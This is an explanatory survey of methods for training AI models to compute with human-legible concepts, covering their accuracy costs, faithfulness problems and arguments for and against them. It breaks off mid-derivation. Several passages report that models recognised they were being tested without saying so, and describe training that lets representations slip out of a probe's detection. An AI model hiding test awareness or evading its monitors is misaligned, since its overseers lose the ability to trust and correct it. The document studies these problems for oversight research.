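# Training AI models to represent the world in human-legible terms: methods, costs and tests

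## What it means to train a model in human-legible terms

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable settings, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are right. Ordinarily, nobody can say what the numbers computed between the input and the output represent. Training a network in human-legible terms means requiring, during training, that some of those numbers represent something a person can name, such as a finding on an X-ray or a quantity in physics. A weaker requirement is that the arithmetic be simple enough for a person to follow. The aim is to make the model easier to check and correct, but either requirement may reduce accuracy or increase the computing power needed.

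### What ordinary training leaves open

A network turns its input (the pixels of an image, the words of a prompt) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer computes a new vector from the previous one, and the final layer computes the output. The vectors in between are the network's *representation* of the input.

The *training loss* is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the right answers. Training repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The loss contains no term for what the model's intermediate vectors mean, so any representation that leads to right answers will do. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

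Those mechanisms can be strange. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where the count starts again after the last hour. Where a person would add and carry, the network used a method built from Fourier transforms (sums of waves), which researchers worked out only in retrospect. They also mention image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of the hide than by the shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A model that detects fish this way can still have an excellent training loss.

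### A knee X-ray, graded two ways

Knee osteoarthritis is a convenient example because doctors already have an agreed vocabulary for it. *Artificial Intelligence Model Assists Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis via Determination of K-L Grade* describes the usual scale, which is named after Kellgren and Lawrence and runs from 0 to 4. A specialist grades a knee by how far the joint space has narrowed, whether bone spurs have formed, and whether the bone under the cartilage has hardened. The same doctor may grade the same knee differently on another day, so even the grades a model is trained to reproduce are somewhat unreliable.

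One way to automate X-ray grading is to train a network on many graded X-rays to predict the grade directly from the pixels. The network gives a grade but no reason for it. It may be relying on bone spurs, but X-rays also carry traces of the clinic that took them, and different clinics see different patients, so a network could predict grades fairly well by recognising the clinic.

The other way is to make the network predict the findings first, then grade from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built graders of both kinds from 36,369 examples. In the second kind, one network maps the pixels to ten findings that radiologists had scored, including bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and a small second network maps those ten numbers alone to a grade. Koh and colleagues call this layer of ten numbers a *concept bottleneck*.

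*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a *concept* as a variable that the model computes with, such as the fourth of the ten numbers, paired with the description that a person sees, such as "bone spurs". A person with enough background must be able to tell whether the concept is present, so "sarcasm" and "step-by-step reasoning" qualify alongside "tourism". The description may not match what the variable represents.

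An easier alternative is to train the direct grader in the normal way and look for bone spurs in its vectors afterwards. This is *post-hoc interpretability*. A common tool for it is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept off a finished network's representation. When Koh and colleagues tried this on their direct grader, the best probe's readings correlated with the radiologists' scores at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck. Even a better probe would show only that the vectors contain information about bone spurs, not that the grade depends on it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the built-in approach, uses this dependence as its criterion. A design counts as built-in if its readable components lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output.

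### Four ways to impose legibility

The knee grader uses a layer of named concepts. Anyone can read its ten findings, and can see how the grade depends on them by altering a finding and watching the grade. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that shows why concepts help. The model's input and answer are both translated into human terms. If a person working from the translated input always reaches the translated answer, the model is interpretable to that person. Checking this pixel by pixel is infeasible, because even a hundred black-or-white pixels allow about 10^30 images, whereas ten findings, each present or absent, allow 1,024 combinations. Checking the findings instead of the pixels works only if the findings include everything the grade depends on.

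A radiologist can see that the model registered a bone spur, but not how it got from the pixels to that finding. Steerling-8B, a much larger language model with about eight billion weights, is also only partly readable. Madsen and colleagues trained it with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Each concept makes its own contribution to the score of a possible next word, and whatever the concepts don't account for appears as a separate remainder. The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's weights and sits on top of a large network that is as unreadable as usual. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantee covers particular questions about an output, not every neuron.

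Where scientists already have equations for physical laws, they can require a network to follow them. For instance, training can penalize a model of a swinging pendulum whenever its predictions create energy from nothing. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places such requirements on a spectrum. At one end, developers train networks with no requirements and have to check them from outside. In the middle, the requirement acts as a constraint during training, often softened so that the training procedure can handle it. At the other end, the requirement is built into the architecture. A soft penalty only discourages violations, while an architecture can make them impossible.

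The readable part is the law and its quantities, which people could already read before training began. How the network computes those quantities remains obscure, as does anything the law doesn't cover. It is also hard to see how this method would apply to the knee example, since no equation converts an X-ray into an arthritis grade.

One method is to simplify the network with a **regulariser**, a term in the training loss that rewards some property besides accuracy. Here that property is usually sparsity, meaning few connections. Nobody has to choose concepts beforehand; researchers hope that a sparse enough network will contain parts that a person can trace and then name.

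In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI pursued this with a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights instead of a penalty. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. The models learned to continue Python code. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The part of the network responsible, called its *circuit*, had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component copies the answer forward. Across twenty simple tasks, circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network with the same loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines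 single connections and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

Sparsity makes a model's circuits possible to read, but someone still has to interpret them, and most of the model stays opaque. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted, and that each of the three circuits the researchers worked through by hand took about a day.

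A developer can feed the readings of an interpretability tool, such as a probe, back into training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) bases a language model's reward on whether probes detect that its claims are factually correct. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses probes and related tools to shape the reward and to filter the texts the model learns from.

This method makes the least of the model readable, only the one or few properties that the tool measures. Unlike the other methods, it also trains the network to improve the tool's reading, which can improve because the behaviour got better or because the representation moved to where the tool no longer detects it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) gives some reason to think that this loss of detection isn't inevitable. Probes for toxic language stayed usable when the model learned from comparisons between better and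 worse answers, though learning from example answers didn't have this benefit.

### Cost and oversight

The *capability cost* of legibility is the accuracy a model loses through the constraint, or the extra computing it needs to reach the same accuracy. It varies widely. Koh and colleagues found none on the knee X-rays, where their best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 of a grade, compared with 0.441 for the direct grader (on a scale shortened by merging the two lowest grades). The direct model misclassified 17.5% of photographs of 200 bird species, while the bottleneck models, which used 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts, misclassified between 19.9% and 24.3%, depending on how they were trained.

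The reports differ more on language models. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer, using matched amounts of compute over a thousandfold range, and found a small penalty that did not grow. They also report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison is a weaker measure of the concept layer's effect because Steerling-8B also had a smaller compute budget. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI call their sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

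The intended benefit of training a model this way is *oversight*, which means that people, or tools acting for them, check what a model does, predict what it will do and correct it when it goes wrong. The knee grader allows a direct kind of correction called an *intervention*. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can overwrite the model's number for that finding and let the model compute the grade again. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten findings with the true values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, they took the true values from the data set and did not test the model with a radiologist making the corrections.

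The researchers used their understanding of a circuit in one of the sparse models to predict when the model would fail. The circuit estimates how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to fail on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

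### A correct effect under an incomplete label

All of this assumes that the readable part of the model is what it appears to be, which Madsen and colleagues divide into two assumptions.

An explanation has *causal faithfulness* if it correctly predicts what happens to the output when someone changes the named variable. Their definition asks for three things. The variable must be part of the computation that produces the output. The change must be one that training prepared the model for, since a network's response to a wholly unfamiliar internal state reveals little. And the prediction must be close:

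|observed change in output − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance fixed in advance. *Semantic faithfulness* concerns the words. The label has to describe correctly and fully what the variable encodes, and the labelled variables together have to account for a large enough share of the output.

Their example is a variable labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. Suppose it is part of a model that scores job applications. According to the explanation, "sports" raised one applicant's score by a certain amount, and when an engineer sets the variable to zero, the score drops by that amount. The explanation is causally accurate, but a manager who reads "sports" has no reason to suspect that gender affected the score. This fault is usually called leakage, and checking the predicted effect will not expose it.

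A model can give correct answers even when its concept labels are swapped. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model that decides whether a digit is even using two concepts, "zero" and "one", each of which has the other's meaning. The second stage has learned to read them in reverse, so every answer is right. Koh and colleagues found a milder mismatch in a model that grades knee X-rays using ten findings. When they gave the findings too little weight in training, the model's ten numbers matched the findings less closely, and replacing those numbers with the radiologists' true scores made the grades slightly worse.

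The opposite failure is an accurately labeled variable that has no effect on the output. A network can report bone spurs as a side output but compute the grade without using them, so overwriting the bone-spur value doesn't change the grade. *Knee-xRAI* (2026), a recent grader, passes this check. Without the evidence on joint-space narrowing, the share of the most severe cases it detects falls from 88% to zero, so its grade clearly depends on that finding.

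Whether to train a model in legible terms therefore depends on how much capability the model loses, what its overseers gain, and whether the part they can read is the computation that produces the output. What the overseers gain tends to depend on that last condition. A radiologist gains nothing by correcting a finding that doesn't affect the model's grade, and one who trusts a label that omits half of what the variable encodes may be worse off than with no label.

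## Arguments for and against imposing legible structure

### Decisions about bail, loans and diagnoses

The best-known argument for readable models concerns decisions about individual people. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, lenders and hospitals should use models whose structure a person can follow instead of opaque models that come with an explanation.

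Part of the argument is that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere. It is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one, and if it imitated perfectly, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, a judge can't tell which 10% of cases to distrust. The imitation may also produce the same outputs using different factors. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record alone. Both correlate with race in the data sets Rudin has worked with, so an imitation that uses race could match the predictions closely. It would then give being black as the reason for a defendant's bad score, even though the original model never used race.

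Rudin's other premise is that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors. A machine-learned three-line rule does equally well on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. The short rule also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

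Legibility can raise accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. When the data was left unchanged, the competing algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models revealed faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved accuracy more than switching algorithms did. The most accurate models at the end of the project were simple ones.

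The best reply is that these examples are unusually favourable. Rudin makes the strongest claim only for structured data, where the columns (age, number of prior arrests) are already concepts, unlike pixels or words. For images, Rudin points to a network that compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a blue jay, and reports that it is roughly as accurate as an ordinary network. But the bird classifiers of Koh and colleagues lost accuracy when they had to base their predictions on named attributes.

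Rudin's medical example is also not decisive. A network for reading chest X-rays had learned to respond to the word "portable" printed on some images, which describes the equipment rather than the lungs. Rudin grants that an opaque model with an explanation would have exposed this too, so the example supports inspecting models whether or not they were built to be readable.

Rudin also concedes that readable models take more work. Experts have to define what counts as readable in each domain, the optimisation is harder, and many organisations have nobody trained to do this work. Rudin argues that avoiding a flawed decision about someone's liberty is worth the analyst's extra time. That seems right for a bail score, but it's less clear for a general-purpose language model, which has no single domain whose experts could define readability.

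### Many models fit the same data

Why would three rules match 130 factors? Rudin's explanation uses the *Rashomon set*, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. The set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Finite data often fail to single out one model, so there can be many models whose error exceeds that of the most accurate one available by only a small amount that the user would accept. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. A developer who finds that model gets legibility and loses no more accuracy than the user would accept.

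The same fact makes it risky to explain whichever model ordinary training produces. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, note that classifiers of similar accuracy, trained on the same data, can give substantially different rankings of input importance. Two knee graders might make equally few errors, one relying mostly on joint space and the other on bone spurs. A doctor who read an explanation of either would learn about that grader and perhaps little about arthritis. A developer who imposes structure at least chooses which kind of mechanism the hospital gets.

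Choosing a readable model doesn't remove the disagreement, though. The set may contain several readable models that contradict each other, and Rudin accepts that a small change in the data can yield a completely different one. Rudin sees this as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. A sceptic would say that experts will pick the model that confirms what they already believe.

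Rudin conjectures that the set contains simple models, with some evidence from tabular data. The conjecture is weakest where larger models keep getting more accurate, as language models have. A small rule list won't come within any useful ε of a large language model's accuracy. A readable network of similar ability may exist but take too much compute to find, and OpenAI's sparse models are roughly in this position.

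### Information that is present but unused

Probes can't establish whether a network uses the information they find, as the knee example showed. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes a related weakness in *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a network's vectors as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. The rewritten vectors only approximate the originals, so the description misses some of the network's computation.

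These tools can also find structure where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" to human emotions because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent problem in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have given plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had not learned anything.

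A strict concept bottleneck avoids the gap between a concept being present in a network and the network using it, because the output can depend only on the concepts in the bottleneck. Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that researchers can also test for use in an ordinary network, by intervening on its internal values. Gao and colleagues agree that this gives stronger evidence, but object that the results are so fine-grained that they rarely explain the model's overall behaviour. Méloux and colleagues want to repair post-hoc work by treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against alternatives.

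Many built-in designs have given up the strict property by including a *side channel*, a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the named concepts. Gao and colleagues still count these designs as built-in but say that they trade some fidelity for capability. The argument from unused information therefore supports these designs only to the extent that their output depends on the concepts.

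### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem that would remain even if researchers could read a network's vectors perfectly. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and one of the AI's networks predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would look the same as if the diamond were there. The network's internal state may still differ between the two cases, because the network has to model how the footage came about. The owner wants a second network, a *reporter*, to read this state and answer "Is the diamond still there?"

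The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases where people know the answer, but two very different reporters would get all of these right. One translates the predictor's state into an answer about the diamond, and the other reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. They disagree only when the cameras would fool a person, which are the cases the owner wanted a reporter for.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider regularisers that might favour the translator, such as a penalty on slow reporters, on the theory that simulating a person takes more work than reading off a fact. Their counterexample is a predictor that represents the vault in terms so foreign that no variable corresponds to "diamond". Translation could then take more work than simulation, and the penalty would favour the reporter that simulates a person.

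Imposing human concepts from the start can solve this problem, because a model that already computes with "the diamond is in the vault" needs no translator, but only if the concept labels come from something better than unaided human judgement, such as a later inspection of the vault. A concept layer usually learns from human labels. In the knee grader, for example, "bone spurs" means the score that a radiologist would give. That does little harm where radiologists are mostly right. Where the labellers are systematically wrong, the variable called "diamond in the vault" may represent what they would believe, in which case the model itself contains the simulator.

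### Readable models of the world

Two proposals put the readable part outside the system that acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The acting network can stay opaque, but people need to read the world model and the specification because the proof doesn't establish that either is right.

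Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. It would generate theories that explain the data and use them to compute how probable an answer is. It would treat a sentence in the training data as evidence that someone wrote it, and assign a separate probability to the sentence being true. This is meant to avoid the simulator described above, which reports what people believe.

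These proposals share the premise that testing cannot cover everything a very capable system might do, so people need a statement about its effects that they can check. The difficulty is the size of that statement. Engineers have good equations for a pendulum and usable ones for a power grid, but a model that predicts how millions of people will respond to a chatbot would be enormous. If a neural network has to learn that model, someone then has to make the network readable. The proposals are convincing for machines with a narrow job and known physics, but for general-purpose assistants they mostly restate the problem of legibility.

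### The bitter lesson and competition

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the standard argument against built-in knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that AI researchers have repeatedly written what they know into their systems, made quick progress, and then lost to general methods that use more computation. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical learning beat hand-written knowledge about words and the vocal tract. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed edge detectors. A list of concepts is also human knowledge, so by his argument a model that must use one should fall further behind models that don't as computing power grows.

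The Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a readable design in which every connection is a curve that a person can plot, fits this pattern. Gao and colleagues cite work finding that these networks are slow and unstable to train and often perform worse than standard networks as size increases.

However, Sutton's examples mostly concern knowledge about how to solve a problem. A concept layer restricts the terms in which a result appears but leaves the network beneath it free to learn. The steady penalty Madsen and colleagues measured is evidence against the strong form of the lesson, but their models were far smaller than the most capable ones. Their design also included a remainder to capture information the concepts miss, which a strict bottleneck discards at every model size.

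Even a constant penalty may deter a company from imposing legible structure. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton is discussing safety work in general, but the argument also applies to a constraint that makes training more expensive. Rudin describes a similar commercial disincentive: a company can charge for each COMPAS score, but nobody would pay for three rules that fit on an index card.

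Supporters of legibility reply that opacity costs money too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that many financial and safety-critical businesses don't use AI because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. If so, a readable model could win customers that an opaque one can't. Regulation could also change the incentives. Rudin suggests forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable one exists or, more mildly, requiring sellers to report how well readable methods perform. The ban wouldn't help if making a language model readable reduced its capability even slightly, but the reporting rule would still show buyers how much capability they would lose by choosing the readable version.

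### Categories that people lack

Even if imposing legible structure had no other drawbacks, a strong model might compute with categories for which people have no words. For example, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and kept some that were missing from human games. A concept layer based on chess books would not have included them. A model required to use such a layer would have to do without these concepts or send them through a side channel.

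Four grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. So people can sometimes learn concepts they lack. But the researchers had first discarded any concept that another network couldn't learn from examples, so the grandmasters saw only the more teachable ones.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, is a more general reply. It holds that very different learners will arrive at roughly the same categories because of how the world is structured. A gas contains countless molecules, but anyone predicting its effects at a distance, even an alien physicist, needs little more than its temperature and pressure.

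Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a theorem that makes part of this precise. Take two X-rays of one knee from different angles, X₁ and X₂. Let H be a human concept that a person could read off either image alone, such as whether there is a large bone spur:

H = f(X₁) = g(X₂)

Let M be a variable inside a model that accounts for everything the images have in common, so that once M is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. Then f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent given M. But both are the same quantity, H, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. So M determines H, which is whether there is a bone spur, however strange M is. If the conditions hold approximately, M approximately determines H.

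The theorem gives only limited support for concept layers. It covers concepts for which the world supplies repeated evidence, so it applies better to bone spurs than to fairness. It shows that the model's variable M determines the human concept H, but M may contain much more than H, as AlphaZero's did. M can also determine H through a function so complicated that nobody finds it, which is the same problem as in the missing diamond example.

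Recent studies of ordinary language models give the hypothesis some support. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's research essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found fewer than 2% of neurons interpretable in an older model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a single neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

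Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. The evidence is also better for the view that people can understand a model's categories than for the view that the model uses human ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". People can follow that history afterwards, but nobody would have listed the resulting category before training.

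### Reading ordinary models instead

If ordinary networks are already that readable, a developer might prefer to train normally and interpret the result. This doesn't make the model less capable, and it works on the strongest models available.

Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued the most ambitious form of this strategy, trying to break networks into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has moved away from that goal because a complete account of a model's mechanisms proved difficult and the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

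Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one built from two copies of a language model. The first copy turns a vector from inside the model into a written description, and the second is trained with it to rebuild the original vector as closely as possible from the description alone. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not write this down.

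That training objective uses no human labels, so it doesn't directly reward descriptions of what a person would believe, but it doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions either. A text could help the second copy rebuild the vector and still mislead a human reader, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey thinks tools of this kind are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

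A neuron whose function can be named is not necessarily a good monitor. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Anthropic's experience can support either side. Years of work on finished models did not produce a full explanation of one. Someone who wants such an explanation could conclude that it has to come from the way developers build the model, while someone who wants to catch particular kinds of misbehaviour could conclude that it was never necessary. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This gives both sides reason to hurry, because overseers who read only the text see less of what led to the answer.

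### Evidence that would count

Most of these disagreements are empirical, and for each claim one can name a result that would weaken it.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A readable model of nearly equal accuracy usually exists | Skilled teams with ample time and compute keep falling well short of the opaque model |
| Built-in concepts lose to scale | The compute penalty stays flat, or shrinks, up to the size of the strongest models |
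| Competition rules out costly constraints | A leading developer accepts a measurable penalty and keeps its customers |
| Strong models rely on categories people can't grasp | Experts learn concepts drawn at random from a strong model, with no filter for teachability |
| Concepts trained on human labels track belief, not fact | The concept stays correct on test cases designed to fool the labellers |
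| Reading ordinary models after training is good enough | Auditors miss planted misbehaviour that they catch in an equally capable concept-trained model |

Experiments like these can't fully settle two of the arguments. The first is that a perfectly faithful explanation would reproduce the model. This is true by definition, so experiments can measure only the harm done by imperfect explanations. The second, eliciting latent knowledge, is a worst-case argument. A reporter that told the truth in a hundred experiments would show that training can produce a translator, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a method that could not produce anything else. Whether a hundred successes are enough depends on what is at stake if the reporter is wrong.

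## Choosing the concepts and counting what they leave out

A developer who wants a model to compute with human concepts first has to decide which concepts it will use and what they mean. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, distinguishes this task from training the model to detect the concepts. A list of words is enough for the first task, but the second usually requires labelled examples.

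In the earliest concept bottlenecks, such as the knee grader, people chose the concepts and labelled the examples. People who use such a model know what its concepts mean and can tell when it gets one wrong. But every training example needs a judgement on every concept. The standard bird data set, with 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, needs almost 3.7 million judgements. Human labels aren't always reliable, either. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found annotator errors or uncertainty in six of the ten data sets that researchers use most for concept models.

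### Incompleteness

Perfect labels are no help with a concept that isn't on the list. Suppose a model has to tell apart ten equally common bird species using attributes such as wing colour and bill shape. Eight of the species each have their own combination of attributes. The other two differ only in a ring around the eye, which nobody put on the list, so they share every listed attribute. A model that receives only the attributes can get the eight right every time, but it has to guess between the last two:

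0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9

It can't exceed 90% accuracy, however large it is and however many photographs it trains on. The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any list. For each combination of concept values c, the best strategy is to give the answer y that is most common among cases with that combination:

highest possible accuracy = Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c)

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, treats a concept set as complete when

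I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here X is the input, C the concept values and Y the right answer. The left-hand side is the average amount of information the input adds about the answer for someone who already knows the concepts. If you told a birdwatcher every listed attribute of a bird and then showed them the photograph, it would measure how much the photograph added, on average, to what they knew about the species. In the example, the input adds nothing in four cases out of five. In the fifth, it decides between two equally likely answers, which is worth one bit, so the average is 0.2 bits.

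*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses a related condition for incompleteness, H(Y | C) > 0, which means that the concepts leave some uncertainty about the answer. The two quantities are connected:

I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the photograph. If the two species looked identical and differed only in their song, H(Y | C) would still be 0.2 bits, but I(Y; X | C) would be zero. The list would omit nothing in the photograph that helps tell the species apart, and an ordinary network would have the same 90% limit. So I(Y; X | C) is a better guide than H(Y | C) to whether the concept list is at fault.

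A developer can estimate how much the concepts leave out by training one classifier on the true concept values and another on those values plus the pixels, then comparing how much probability each gives to the right answers. The first classifier has to be flexible enough to use the concepts properly. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that an unsuitable final stage and an incomplete concept set cause much the same symptoms, including lower accuracy.

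Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are normally incomplete, because labels are expensive and it's hard to foresee every concept a task will need. An incomplete set also limits what an overseer can correct. A radiologist, for example, can't correct a finding if the model has no variable for it. Skirzyński and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark in which a bottleneck with a missing concept stayed less accurate than an ordinary network, even after they had corrected every concept it had.

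The obvious remedy is to add concepts. If no more labelled concepts are available, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* recommends concluding that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model, at least with that data set. Other researchers add a side channel, and some, such as Espinosa Zarlenga, defend letting the concept variables carry some extra information.

The list of concepts has to stay short enough for people to inspect. A list can also be complete but useless as an explanation. If a developer adds "is a barn swallow" and the other species names as concepts, I(Y; X | C) falls to zero, but the explanation for the label "barn swallow" only repeats the label.

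### Concepts from a language model or from the network itself

A developer can easily get a long list of concepts by asking a language model which visible features distinguish one class from another. Some of these lists have thousands of entries, but the language model usually writes them without seeing the images. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that lists for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". Experts' lists can have a milder form of this fault. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) notes that people and language models usually choose concepts without reference to the training data or to the network that has to detect them, so the concepts may miss important variation or be hard to detect.

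De Santis and colleagues at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan instead start with a network that has already learned the task. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's vectors into candidate features. The language model GPT-4.1 then writes a short name for each feature, based on ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. The prompt forbids class names, which rules out the barn swallow trick.

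The researchers regard each name as only a hypothesis about what a feature responds to, so they don't use these features directly as concepts. Instead, GPT-4.1 also labels up to about 1,000 images per concept, marking whether the named thing is present, and a new concept layer is trained on those labels. A simple final layer then computes the answer from the concepts. The concepts therefore come from the original network's features, but GPT-4.1's labels determine what each new variable is trained to represent. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts.

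The table compares accuracy when about five concepts, on average, account for at least 95% of the evidence the model uses for a class.

| Images | Original network | Concepts extracted from it | Best rival with concepts written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 everyday categories) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

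The last row somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the rival that did best on birds and skin lesions required too many resources to run on ImageNet. Extraction also doesn't guarantee good results. The earlier method *Discover-then-Name* (2024) takes its concepts from CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with captions, and it reached at most 48.1% on birds in the same comparison. A network trained on the task itself may have more useful concepts to extract. All the concept models lost accuracy, and in MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis says that black-box models still outperform the new method.

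A control experiment makes the accuracies harder to interpret. De Santis and colleagues repeated their procedure on the bird data with random words in place of the concept names. The real concepts gave better accuracy when each decision used three to five of them, but the random words did about as well when each decision used ten or more. A final layer that can combine enough variables can recover much of the original network's information, whatever the variables are called. So high accuracy is evidence that a vocabulary is well chosen only if each decision uses few concepts, and even then the random words did much better than chance.

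Extraction can also carry over irrelevant cues that the original network relies on. If the network recognises fish by the anglers' fingers, "fingers" may well appear among the concepts. That would be useful to an auditor, but nobody should build the concept into the next model. *Concepts from Representations* addresses this by having a language model score the candidates and discarding unsuitable ones, such as those that describe the background. Naming the concepts can also introduce errors. De Santis and colleagues found concepts about skin tone attached to ordinary moles, probably because the highlighting had marked the skin around the mole and GPT-4.1 overinterpreted it.

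### Why data alone cannot choose the concepts

In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that a network cannot identify a *disentangled* representation from unlabelled data alone. In such a representation, each independent factor behind the data, such as an object's size or colour, has its own variable. Researchers have long looked for ways to learn one without labels, which would be simpler than having people name and label the concepts.

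A small case shows why. Suppose pictures of a ball vary in two ways, size (z₁) and brightness (z₂). The two are independent, and each follows the same bell curve, centred on zero. Now define two blends:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

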